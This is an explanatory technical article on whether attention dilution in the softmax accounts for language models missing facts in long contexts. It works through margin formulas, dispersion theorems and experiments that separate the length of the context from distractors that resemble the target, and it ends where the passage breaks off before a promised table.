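# Does Attention Dilution Explain Why Language Models Miss Information in Long Contexts?

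## What goes wrong in long contexts, and what might cause it?

Large language models read an input, called the context, and predict what comes next. They process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. By March 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered models that accept a million tokens at once, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). Yet a model can miss a fact surrounded by a lot of other text, then answer correctly when the other text is removed. One proposed cause is attention dilution. Models use earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which divides a fixed total of weight among all the tokens read so far, so every added token takes some weight from the relevant passage.

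### One trial, step by step

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested whether five small open models could retrieve a number from a long context. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" somewhere within up to about 32,000 tokens of other material. The context ended with a question about the code and the opening words of the answer, so the model only had to supply the number. Liu also ran each trial without the surrounding material as a baseline.

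The sentence with the code is the target, and all other text is a distractor. Some of Liu's distractors were neutral filler made of random numbers, random words, or one repeated sentence. Others were hard distractors, sentences of the same form as the target that mostly gave codes for other nouns. A few of these happened to give a different code for the river, which makes them rival statements.

The model keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. At first, this vector encodes little more than which token it belongs to. Each layer then adds its output to the vector, and models of this size have around two dozen layers. The last token in the river trial is "is", and by the top layer its vector must contain enough information to predict "4821". That information starts out thousands of tokens away. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language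 models, attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another.

Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies the vector at each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors. The query vector represents what sort of earlier text is relevant at this point. The key vector represents what a token has to match against, and the value vector holds the content that the head will pass on. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give the standard formulas, which for a head working at token i come to this:

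score of token j = (query at i · key at j) / √d

weight of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens up to i

output at i = sum over all tokens of weight × value

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle line is the softmax, which turns scores of any value into positive weights that sum to one. Because of the exponential, a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight.

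In the river trial, a useful head at the final "is" gives high scores to the digits of the code and low scores to the other tokens. Target attention is the total weight on the target's tokens. Liu measured it from the final token and averaged it over the eight heads that put the most weight on the target in the baseline. If a head's target attention is 0.4, the target's values get 40 percent of the weight in its output, and the values of other tokens get the remaining 60 percent.

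### Three failures

Accuracy can fall as the text around an unchanged target grows. Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line logical bug in the code of OLMo, an open language-model project, and asked Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find and fix it. They kept the bug in place while expanding the excerpt from 5 lines to 10,000. They also wrote bank logs of 25 to 500 operations, each containing exactly one error, such as a payment applied twice, and asked for the error type and transaction number. Accuracy dropped sharply with length on both tasks. Letting the models write out their reasoning first helped on short inputs but hardly at all on the longest.

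Neither task isolates the effect of length, though, because the extra code resembles the code around the bug, and a longer log gives the model more arithmetic to check. Neutral filler did much less harm in Liu's trials. Four of the five models kept an accuracy of at least 0.97 with up to 4,000 tokens of filler, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so with up to 32,000.

Models lose more accuracy when the added text resembles the target. Liu replaced the neutral filler with sentences in the same form as the target, keeping the context length and the target's position fixed. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B was then between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. All of those contexts contained at least one rival statement, so the result does not isolate the effect of other hard distractors. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber found a similar pattern across 18 larger and better-known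 models, whose accuracy fell with length and fell further with hard distractors.

Models can also miss a target in the middle of the context more often than one near the start or end, a pattern that Nelson Liu and colleagues named in *Lost in the Middle*. But Hong and colleagues found no notable variation in accuracy when they placed targets at eleven positions in the context.

### How the strongest models do now

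These failures have quickly become less frequent in frontier models. A common test is multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes much the same request several times, and it must return the reply to a specific one, such as the third. The eight-needle version contains eight such requests, so the other seven replies act as hard distractors.

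OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on the eight-needle test for contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% for contexts of 512,000 to a million. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% in those ranges. In March of that year, *Long Context Benchmarks* reported a score of 76% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens.

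Comparable figures for other companies' newest models are scarce. OpenAI's table has no figures for Claude or Gemini, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only one benchmark under long context, the programming test ProgramBench. LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* ranks DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max first on a separate million-token variant of MRCR, with a score of 0.835, but it covers only three models.

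Models still do worse on harder tasks as the input gets longer. GraphWalks gives the model a list of links between nodes and asks it to search outward from one node. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic results quoted by Agentpedia, a site that summarises model releases. A score of 100 means the model listed every correct node and no wrong ones. Some of that drop probably has nothing to do with retrieval. As Hong and colleagues point out, a longer GraphWalks input means a bigger graph, which makes the problem harder. When the task was only to list the parents of a node, the same model still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

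Astra's results strongly suggest that language models don't have to fail at a million tokens. It is much less clear what changed between Sol and Astra. OpenAI reports the best score across effort settings, so the model may have reasoned at some length before answering. People outside the company cannot inspect its attention weights, so anyone studying the mechanism has to work with open models. Those in Liu's river trials had at most 3 billion parameters, and their failures are far cruder than any in the frontier scores.

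### Four explanations

Under the attention dilution hypothesis, the target's score stays the same as the context grows, but the other tokens add to the softmax denominator, so the target gets a smaller share of attention. If this is what happens, errors should depend on how many distractors there are and how high they score. A handful of high-scoring distractors should cause more errors than thousands with very low scores. To keep attention on the target steady, the gap between its score and a distractor's would have to grow with the logarithm of the context length. Masking the distractors from attention should restore accuracy.

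Dilution alone doesn't explain why models do worse when the target is in the middle of the context. The softmax denominator is a sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter. Moving the target therefore doesn't change the denominator at the final token, unless position changes the attention scores.

A model could also miss information because of positional bias, the tendency to use or ignore text because of its position, whatever its content. Many open models encode distance by rotating their query and key vectors, a method called rotary position embedding (RoPE), so the same pair of vectors can produce a different attention score when the tokens are farther apart. If positional bias is the cause, moving the target information should change accuracy even when every word of the context stays the same. The effect should also appear with neutral filler, which competes little for attention.

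Training data may be the deeper cause. It may contain few texts in which the right next word depends on a sentence 30,000 tokens earlier, which gives a model little chance to learn large score margins at that range. If so, two models with the same architecture but different training data should fail to different degrees, and further training on long-range retrieval should reduce the errors without any change to the attention formula. This explanation is compatible with dilution. Attention scores depend on matrices learned in training, so poor training data could leave the margins too small to offset dilution in a long context.

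The failure may also occur after attention has retrieved the right information. The heads may copy "4821" into the residual stream at the final token, but later layers may still make another number the more likely output, perhaps because a rival statement's code was copied there too. If so, attention to the target should be about as high in failed trials as in successful ones. Researchers should also be able to decode the right answer from the residual stream when the model gives a wrong one, and increasing attention to the target should help little.

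### Three ways to lose attention on the target

Low attention to the target is not enough to show dilution. Suppose the target is a single token, and a head gives it a score of 10 and each of 1,000 distractor tokens a score of 0. The target then gets 96% of the attention weight. Any one of three changes would reduce that to about 40%.

Attention dilution, in the strict sense, happens when the target's score stays the same but the softmax denominator grows, which lowers the target's attention weight. For example, the number of distractor tokens can rise from 1,000 to 32,000 while each still scores 0.

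The target's attention weight can also fall while the number of distractors stays at 1,000, if the target's score drops from 10 to 6.5. Added text could lower the score, even if it received no attention weight itself, by changing the vectors from which the head computes the query or the target's key. Greater distance between the query and the target could also lower it.

Alternatively, the target can keep its score of 10 while one distractor reaches 10.35. This might happen if a second sentence gave the river a different code, since its key would be nearly identical to the target's. The distractor enlarges the denominator, as in dilution, but the head now ranks the wrong token first, and a remedy for dilution will not correct the ranking. Multiplying every score by 1.2, which sharpens the softmax, raises the target's weight from 41% to 84% in the case of the 32,000 weak distractors, but slightly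 lowers it in the case of one distractor at 10.35.

Researchers often use "dilution" more loosely. Bansal and colleagues use "score dilution" for cases where many distractors score close to the target, and their formal condition also admits distractors that score above it. Liu treats the harm done by rival statements as something that dilution theories predict. Both usages are reasonable for predicting errors, but they make it less clear what to fix. The three cases above end at nearly the same weight, so telling them apart requires the scores before the softmax.

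### Four tests of a causal claim

If lost attention causes the errors, attention to the target should fall as errors rise. This is easy to check, but finding it would rule out few other explanations. A longer context could reduce attention and separately cause errors, which would produce the same correlation.

Attention to the target should therefore also predict errors among trials of the same length with the target in the same position. Holding length and position fixed removes the most obvious confounders, but some remain. For example, a rival statement can reduce attention to the target and, independently, cause errors in the layers after attention. Liu recorded attention and the probability of the right answer in the same run of the model but altered neither, so Liu describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

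A stronger test is to restore attention on the target without changing the text. If dilution causes the errors, accuracy should recover. If the model still makes mistakes with attention back at the baseline level, something else is causing them. A positive result is harder to interpret, because an experimenter who raises the weights on the right tokens also shows the model which tokens are right. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by briefly training a model's query matrices on the given context, without marking the target, to widen the score margin. However, this training may change more than the attention on the target.

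The converse intervention reduces target attention in a short context, where the model answers correctly, to test whether this reproduces the failure. The reduction should match the one caused by the long context, since any model will fail if it cannot read the code at all. If target attention is 0.6 when the river sentence stands alone and 0.2 among thousands of distractors, a researcher would lower it to 0.2 in the short context and count the errors. The researcher must also choose where to send the removed weight, because sending it to a harmless token is a different experiment from sending it to a rival code. If the model errs about as often as it did in the long context, lost attention is enough to account for the failure. If it still answers 4821, something else about the long context must be contributing to the failure.

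## How can added text take attention from the target?

Softmax makes a token's attention weight depend on every other token in the context, including tokens irrelevant to the question. Simple algebra shows how much weight the target can lose this way.

### The weight formula

Take one head at one query position in a context of T tokens, and suppose for now that the target is a single token. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction for its weight by exp(target score) gives

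target weight = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−margin) over all other tokens)

where a token's margin is the target's score minus that token's score. Every other token adds a positive term to the sum, so an extra token always lowers the target's weight if the existing scores stay the same. Papers often give margins in nats, the natural unit for exponentials.

The terms vary greatly in size. A token with a margin of 10 adds 0.000045 to the sum, while a token that ties with the target adds 1, about the same as 22,000 of the weaker tokens combined. In the earlier example, where the target scores 10 and each distractor scores 0, going from 1,000 distractors to 32,000 raises the sum from 0.045 to 1.45, so the target's weight falls from 0.96 to 0.41. Adding a single token that ties with the target to the shorter context has almost as large an effect, cutting the weight from 0.96 to 0.49.

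A target such as "4821" may take up several tokens. If four target tokens have the same score, the other tokens' sum counts for a quarter as much against their combined weight as it would against a single target token. This adds log 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the target's margin.

### How large a margin does the target need?

Bansal and colleagues prove a simple cap on the target's weight, which they call the score-dilution lemma. Suppose at least m distractor tokens score no more than Δ below the target. Each has a margin of at most Δ, so each adds at least exp(−Δ) to the sum. All remaining tokens add something positive, and leaving them out can only make the weight look larger. Therefore

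target weight ≤ 1 / (1 + m·exp(−Δ))

The target's attention weight can be at most 0.42 when ten distractor tokens score within 2 nats of it, and at most 0.07 when a hundred do, no matter how low all the other tokens score.

If a fixed fraction of the context scores within a fixed distance of the target, m grows in proportion to context length and the cap falls towards zero. For example, if 1% of tokens score within 5 nats of the target, the cap is 0.94 at 1,000 tokens, 0.32 at 32,000 and about 0.01 at a million. Whether such a fraction exists depends on the text and the head. A log of near-identical bank transactions might well have one. A context padded with random words may contain no token that scores that close to the target, in which case the lemma gives no useful cap.

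A similar argument gives a margin that is large enough to protect the target. If every distractor has a margin of at least γ, the T − 1 other tokens add at most (T − 1)·exp(−γ) to the sum. The target's weight is then at least 1 / (1 + (T − 1)·exp(−γ)). Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for γ gives

γ = log((T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε)

For a weight of 0.9, ε is 0.1 and the margin comes to log(9(T − 1)).

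| Tokens in context | Uniform margin needed for a weight of 0.9 | Target weight at a uniform margin of 10 | The same, plus one tied rival token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 nats | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 32,000 | 12.6 nats | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 nats | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 nats to the margin needed.

This logarithmic growth, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a requirement, is necessary only in the worst case, where every distractor sits at the minimum margin. If one distractor trails the target by 5 nats and all the others trail by 20, the target keeps 0.99 of the weight even at a million tokens. Bansal and colleagues also give the exact condition, which compares the target's score with the logarithm of the other tokens' summed exponentials. To hold 0.9 of the weight, the target's score must exceed that logarithm by log 9, or 2.2 nats. The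 target's weight therefore depends on the whole distribution of distractor scores, and context length is only a rough guide to that distribution.

### Why the first hard distractors cost the most

In the table, a tied rival token costs the target almost half of all attention at 1,000 tokens and next to nothing at a million, where neutral text has already taken nearly everything. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, work out a similar pattern for contexts of fixed length, in which hard distractors replace easier ones. Let p be the hard share of the distractor text. Then

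target weight = 1 / (1 + c + (1 − p)·a + p·b)

Here a is what the distractors would add to the sum if all were easy, b is what they would add if all were hard, and c is what the question and instructions add. Hard distractors have smaller margins, so b is larger than a and the denominator D grows linearly with p. The target's weight therefore falls, with slope −(b − a)/D², which is steepest at p = 0, where D is smallest. The second derivative, 2(b − a)²/D³, is always positive, so the weight is strictly convex in p and falls more slowly as p rises.

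Gao and colleagues illustrate this with 100 distractor passages and scores of 9 for the target, 8 for hard distractors and 1 for easy ones. When all the distractors are easy, the target gets 0.97 of the attention. Replacing one easy passage with a hard one lowers that to 0.71, replacing ten lowers it to 0.21, and replacing all hundred lowers it to 0.03. The first ten hard passages reduce the target's share by 76 percentage points, and the other ninety reduce it by 19. Swapping half of the hundred hard passages back for easy ones would therefore raise the target's share only from 0.03 to 0.05.

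The formula makes two simplifications. First, it gives all distractors of one type the same margin. In practice, scores vary within a type, and this variation enlarges the denominator because a score above the average adds more to a sum of exponentials than a score equally far below it takes away. Second, the derivation drops the number of tokens in the target passage because it is small compared with the amount of distractor text. But in a passage of 125 equally scored tokens, counting all of them instead of one is equivalent to raising a single token's score by 4.8 nats. Including this number raises the curve but leaves it convex.

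Attention can follow a convex curve even if accuracy does not. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever target attention is above 0.05. In the example above, the first fifty hard passages would lower target attention by more than 0.9 without reducing accuracy, but accuracy would collapse soon afterwards.

### What happens if scores have a ceiling?

A model could withstand any amount of added text if its margins grew fast enough with length, but theorems show that in standard transformers they cannot keep growing that fast indefinitely.

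*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) makes an early version of the argument. It studies small transformers that decide whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one. In one of these networks, the first symbol gets an attention score of c and every other position gets 0, but all the symbols' values feed into the answer. With n positions in total, the network is right on every string only if c is greater than log(n − 1), the score at which the first symbol gets exactly half of the attention weight. Training on short strings does not require c to be large enough for longer ones, so the network should fail on those.

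The networks that Chiang and Cholak trained behaved much like this. Networks trained on strings of 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing on test strings of 1,000. Networks trained on shorter strings put less weight on the first symbol.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a much more general result. Suppose that all of a head's scores lie between fixed limits, and let δ be the distance between those limits. No margin can then be larger than δ. A token does best when it has the highest possible score and all others have the lowest, so in a context of n tokens its weight is at most

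1 / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−δ))

With δ fixed, this falls towards zero as n grows, roughly as exp(δ)/n. Every token's weight must eventually become tiny, which Veličković and colleagues call dispersion.

Their theorem also explains why the scores have limits. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its token vectors start in a bounded region. Feedforward layers, which process each token separately, are continuous functions, so they map that region to another bounded one. Attention layers take weighted averages, which cannot fall outside the range of their inputs. So after any fixed number of layers, the queries and keys lie in a region whose size doesn't depend on context length, and the limits on their scores don't depend on it either. The theorem covers heads that read the whole context. It doesn't apply to a head that reads only the latest 1,000 tokens, because n stops growing for that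 head.

Attention can disperse even without the exponential in softmax. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) covers replacing the exponential with any smooth positive function that does not depend on context length. If the scores are bounded, each weight still lies between two constants, both divided by the context length. To avoid dispersion, a replacement would have to change with length or give some tokens a weight of exactly zero.

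The theorem guarantees dispersion at some length, but that length may be far beyond any real context. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and recorded the spread between the highest and lowest scores in each head. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the average spread was 5.7 nats, which would cap a single token's weight at about 0.07 at that length. But the widest spread in the 7-billion-parameter model was 32.7 nats. If that spread stayed the same as the context grew, the cap would remain above 0.9 until about 18 trillion tokens. The average is weak evidence about retrieval, because many of the heads with narrow spreads may have no role in picking out single tokens.

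Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head network to report the class of the largest item in sets of 5 to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 70.1% on sets of 512 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Dilution probably accounts for only part of this drop. The items' values were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the two largest values also shrinks, from 1/17 in a set of 16 to 1/16,385 in a set of 16,384.

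### More distractors, better distractors

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) studies distractors that score close to the target, using a model of the highest value among many random scores. It treats the scores of N distractors as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The target's score has a fixed upper limit, so there is some score b at which a single distractor alone would push the target's weight below the level the language model needs.

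If one draw stays below b with probability q, all N stay below it with probability q to the power N. If q is 0.9999, that probability is 0.90 for 1,000 distractors and 0.04 for 32,000. The highest of N draws grows roughly as σ·√(2 log N), so the target's score has to grow at least that fast. Ghaffari and colleagues' claim about errors depends entirely on their assumption that a model does no better than some base rate once the target's attention weight falls below the threshold.

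The square root makes this growth look mild. With σ equal to 1, going from 1,000 distractors to a million raises the top distractor's score by only about 1.5, whereas the uniform margin in the table rises by 6.9. The two differ because the model includes only the top distractor's effect. Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge that growth of the whole denominator can also cause failure, and when σ is small this matters far more. At 32,000 distractors with σ equal to 1, the top distractor scores a little over 4 and contributes less than 1% of the distractors' sum, but the target would still need a score of about 13 to receive 0.9 of the weight. At this length, the few highest-scoring distractors dominate the sum only when σ is above roughly 4.6.

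Real scores fit the bell curve only loosely. Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumption on two open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, with 20 to 100 distractor sentences. They used the logarithm of the attention each sentence received as a proxy for the raw scores. These values deviated from a bell curve in both models and were not independent at 100 sentences. In Llama-3, the average maximum was still within 7% of √(2 log N). In Gemma-3, it was close to that prediction at 20 and 100 sentences, but about 1.5 times the predicted value at 50.

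Ghaffari and colleagues define the theorem's N as the number of distractors with a realistic chance of scoring near the target, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens. This definition is sensible, but nobody can determine N from a prompt, so a failed prediction could always mean that N was smaller than it seemed.

### How fast would scores have to grow?

Suppose a model multiplies all its attention scores by a factor β that increases with the number of tokens, n. If β grows too slowly, attention spreads too evenly across the tokens, but if it grows too fast, each head attends to only one token and can't combine information from several. Researchers use critical scaling theory to look for a growth rate between these extremes.

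Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, start with an idealised layer in which each token has a score of 1 with itself and a lower score, ρ, with every other token. They multiply the scores by β = γ log n, where γ is a constant. In the denominator, a token's own term is then n^γ, and the other tokens' terms add up to about n^(1 + γρ). These are equal at a critical value, γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below it, every weight is close to 1/n and the layer pulls all tokens towards the same average. Above it, each token attends only to itself and no information passes between tokens. At the critical value, the scaled gap between 1 and ρ is log n, which is again the margin that gives one token half the weight. Chen and colleagues prove that log n remains the right order when the scores between tokens vary within fixed limits. Qwen and some other models already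 use multipliers of this kind.

Other assumptions about the scores lead to other rates. If the scores are random draws from a bell curve, β only has to grow as √(log n). The highest of n draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so multiplying the scores by a factor that grows as √(log n) makes that gap proportional to log n.

In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) scatter n keys at random over a sphere in d dimensions and find that the critical rate for the multiplier β is n^(2/(d − 1)). The multiplier leaves substantial weight only on keys within about 1/√β of the query. The number of keys that close is proportional to n/β^((d − 1)/2), and the critical rate keeps this number constant as n grows. β therefore has to grow in proportion to n in three dimensions, but in 128 dimensions a context a thousand times longer needs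 a β only about 11% larger.

Bruno and colleagues attribute these different laws to the geometry of the competing scores and see no conflict between the models. If they are right, there is no universal rate at which attention must sharpen, and we cannot derive the rate for a trained model from theory alone. The idealised layers also don't include a question with a right answer, so although a few of the closest keys keep their weight at the critical rate, the closest one could belong to a rival statement.

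### From one head to a whole model

These results show that added text can dilute attention, and that enough added text will do so if attention scores are bounded. But a trained model has several ways to keep attention on the target at realistic lengths, so experiments are needed to tell whether dilution causes the errors people see.

A model can learn larger margins. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises the required uniform margin from 9.1 to 16.0 nats, a factor of about 1.8. Because scores are products of queries and keys, making both vectors a third longer would be enough. Veličković and colleagues show that larger query and key matrices allow wider spreads of scores. Training can produce these spreads if it includes contexts long enough to need them. Larger scores would still not help against a rival statement that already outscores the target.

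The worked examples above also assume that adding text leaves the existing scores unchanged. In a real model, added text can change them, because earlier layers rewrite the vectors that later heads use to compute scores. The dispersion theorem allows for such changes and still limits the target's weight, but the limit may only matter in contexts far longer than real ones. In shorter contexts, the changes could protect the target. In the river trial, an early head could mark every sentence that mentions the river, and a later head could then give unmarked sentences very low scores. Early layers might also copy the code to a later token in the same sentence, such as the full stop, so that a head could retrieve the code while putting little weight on its digits.

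A model also doesn't depend on a single head. Bansal and colleagues note that their lemmas apply to each head separately, so a model can lose the target in most of its heads and still read it through one with a large margin. But the heads aren't fully independent, because the same added tokens enter the denominator of every head that reads the whole context. Dispersion in one layer also doesn't force dispersion in the next. Veličković and colleagues point out that residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step, keep tokens distinct even when attention has dispersed.

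A model that writes out its reasoning gets more chances to read the target, since each new token brings new queries. Bansal and colleagues prove that this help is limited: in a single attention layer, the share of the target's value vector in a new token's output equals that token's own attention weight on the target. If every reasoning token gives the target 1% of its attention, the target's value vector makes up only 1% of each token's output. A later token could still give the target more attention. For example, after writing "the code of the river", a model may form a query that matches the target much more closely than the original question did.

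The effect of lost weight also depends on where the weight goes. Many heads put a lot of weight on a token they do not use for content, usually the first in the context. This token is called an attention sink. In the 1,000-token example, a sink with the same attention score as the target cuts the target's weight to 0.49, just as a tied rival does. But if the sink's value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the head's output, whereas the rival adds a competing answer.

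Chiang and Cholak describe an extreme case, a transformer that gives the right answer at every length even though the target's weight shrinks towards zero. Its task is again to check whether a string begins with a one, but every position except the first has a value of exactly zero in the part of the vector that decides the answer. If c is 1, the first symbol gets less than 0.3% of the weight at 1,000 positions. The output is still on the correct side of one half, though only just, and the network made no errors on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Chiang and Cholak don't expect training to find this solution, because the values in a trained network are unlikely to be exactly zero. A language model has more room for error, because it needs only enough of the target's signal to make the right token more likely than any other.

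## Does the amount of added text do the harm, or its content?

A longer context usually contains more text that resembles the target, so either the added length or the similar text could explain a drop in accuracy. In the softmax formula, a few tokens with scores close to the target's can outweigh thousands of low-scoring tokens. Researchers have tested which matters in practice by changing the text while keeping the length fixed, and by adding text that should hardly compete with the target.

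### Same length, different text

In the river trials, Liu made four versions of each context, all with the same target and question. The first was the short baseline, and the second had neutral filler. The third had competing sentences in the same positions as the filler, each giving a code for a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. The fourth, masked version kept the neutral filler's positions but blocked all attention to it. The five models came from four families.

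Qwen2.5-1.5B kept nearly all of its accuracy with neutral filler and lost most of it with competing sentences. Liu also compared the probability of the right code in each longer version with its probability in the short one. At 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers typically lowered that probability by less than half a percent (0.004 nats), while competing sentences lowered it to under 1% of its original value (a drop of 4.76 nats). The length was the same, so only the content can explain the difference.

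Neutral filler wasn't harmless to every model. OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell to 0.91 with only 2,048 tokens of it.

### Rival statements leave the question without a right answer

Most of the damage came from rival statements. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss ranged across models from 0.02 to 0.34 nats without a rival and from 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one. Liu also inserted up to five sentences about other nouns, but the number of these sentences explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the loss. These comparisons stop at 2,048 tokens because every longer context contained a rival.

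Nothing in the prompt marks one code for the river as the right one, so if the context contains more than one, even a perfect reader can only guess. Accuracy in the contexts with rivals was between 0.25 and 0.52, which is about what guessing would achieve. Given the average numbers of rivals that Liu reports, picking one of the river's codes at random would score roughly 0.43 at 512 tokens and 0.27 at 2,048.

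At 32,000 tokens, the contexts held about 50 rival answers on average. Guessing would then be right about 2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than that. But the neutral and competing texts still differ mainly in whether the question has one answer or dozens. The comparison therefore shows how contradictory input affects a model, and is much weaker evidence that models overlook a fact when similar sentences surround it.

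Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, avoided this ambiguity by asking only for the most recent values. Their prompts listed 46 keys, such as "visual art" or "landform", and updated each key's value between 3 and 400 times, with the updates shuffled together. Models could confuse a key's earlier values with its last one, but the question still had a right answer. Wang and Sun borrowed the design from psychology research on proactive interference, in which older memories disrupt the recall of newer ones.

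Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Medium-sized and large models started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates per key, accuracy had fallen to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models, while the large ones stayed relatively accurate. With few updates, the wrong answers tended to be values from just before the last one. With more updates, they came from much earlier in the list, and eventually many had never appeared in the prompt. Telling the models to ignore the earlier values helped only a little.

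This is good evidence that rivals cause errors even when the model has a rule for rejecting them. It doesn't separate the effect of rivals from the effect of length, because going from 3 updates per key to 400 also lengthens the list from 138 entries to 18,400. Wang and Sun therefore ran a second experiment at a fixed length, but they varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report and kept the number of rivals in the context constant. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly every time with two keys and less than 5% of the time with 46, which is a large effect of workload.

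They also arranged the updates in strict sequence instead of shuffling them. Accuracy then stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and dropped abruptly to near zero beyond it. Accuracy therefore depends on the order of the updates as well as their number, and order changes a softmax denominator only if it changes the scores.

### Distractors that resemble the target but don't contradict it

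Gao and colleagues tested hard distractors that leave the question with a single answer. For each question, drawn from four standard question-answering datasets, they hid one passage containing the answer among other passages of 100 to 150 tokens. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, after a language model removed any that contained the answer. The rest of the context was either one repeated filler sentence or random Wikipedia passages.

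At 128,000 tokens, a small share of hard text caused much of the drop in scores. On Natural Questions, one of the four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% when all the distractors were repeated filler, 72.5% when a tenth of them were hard, and 62.0% when all of them were. The first tenth accounts for 58% of the total drop. Qwen2.5-7B fell even faster on TriviaQA, from 81.0% to 63.0% when only 1% of the distractor text, about ten passages, was hard.

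This shape matches the convex curve that the dilution formula gives for target attention, but not every result follows it. In Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model tested, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 99.5% to 95.5% to 87.0%, so the first tenth caused only about a third of the loss. At 4,000 tokens, where a tenth of the context is about three passages, the first tenth caused no loss for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

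Hong and colleagues lowered accuracy with even less distracting text. In one test, they asked models for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. They wrote four distractors that nearly answered the question, such as advice from a professor or the classmate's worst advice, and checked that the surrounding essays contained no other answer. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The effect was larger in longer contexts.

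Some of the four sentences caused many more errors than others. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. Four sentences add almost nothing to the length of a long context, so their effect must come from their content.

Two other experiments use the same logic. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) keeps the number of passages fixed and their length nearly constant, but replaces the distractors that a search engine ranks highest with lower-ranked ones from the same collection. No distractor contains the answer string. With the lower-ranked distractors, the model recovers some of the answers it had lost. *Back to the Question* (2026) tests models that read images, replacing each distracting image with a black one of the same size, which keeps the number and positions of the tokens unchanged.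 On three benchmarks, this substantially reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

### Filtering out the hard distractors

If hard distractors cause most of the harm, removing them should help far more than removing other text. Tests of this can go wrong when the filter used to remove distractors also deletes part of the target, a confound that *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) sets out to measure. Gao and colleagues built their contexts from labelled passages, so they could remove distractors and leave the target intact.

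They compared two procedures that shorten a context from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. Filter Hard starts with 80% hard and 20% random passages and removes hard ones. Filter Random starts with the opposite mixture and removes random ones. Multiplying the listed share of hard passages by the context length gives the amount of hard text at each step.

| Context length (tokens) | Hard text under Filter Hard | Hard text under Filter Random |
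|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 105,000 | 26,000 |
| 110,000 | 84,000 | 26,000 |
| 89,000 | 63,000 | 26,000 |
| 69,000 | 43,000 | 26,000 |
| 47,000 | 21,000 | 26,000 |
| 27,000 | 1,000 | 26,000 |

By the 47,000-token step, Filter Hard has removed four fifths of the hard text, while Filter Random has removed none. Yet accuracy rose by nearly the same amount under both procedures down to that step, in both models tested. Filter Hard did better only at 27,000 tokens, by which point it had removed almost all the hard text. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from making the context shorter.

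This result is hard to get from their dilution formula if random passages compete as weakly as repeated filler. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured average margins of 7 to 10 nats for filler and 2 to 3 for hard distractors, so one hard token adds about 340 times as much to the denominator as one filler token. With those margins, cutting the context from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 would make target attention up to five times as large under Filter Hard but only about 1% larger under Filter Random.

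But random passages may compete much more than filler does, because they contain names, dates and places that might look like an answer. If each random token counted half as much as a hard one, the distractors' part of the denominator would shrink by a factor of 3.5 under Filter Hard and 2.2 under Filter Random. Both procedures would help, and Filter Hard would still help more once the hard text was gone. This is an inference, since Gao and colleagues measured margins only for hard distractors and repeated filler.

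The accuracy figures give some support to the idea that the content of the added text matters, not only its amount. With no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.0% on TriviaQA among 128,000 tokens of filler and 42.5% among the same amount of random Wikipedia text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 2.5 points on TriviaQA but 21 points on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts.

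We can also use the same figures to check how much the inference explains. Three of the settings each contain about 26,000 tokens of hard text, but their contexts differ in length. The table shows accuracy in these settings, averaged over the four datasets.

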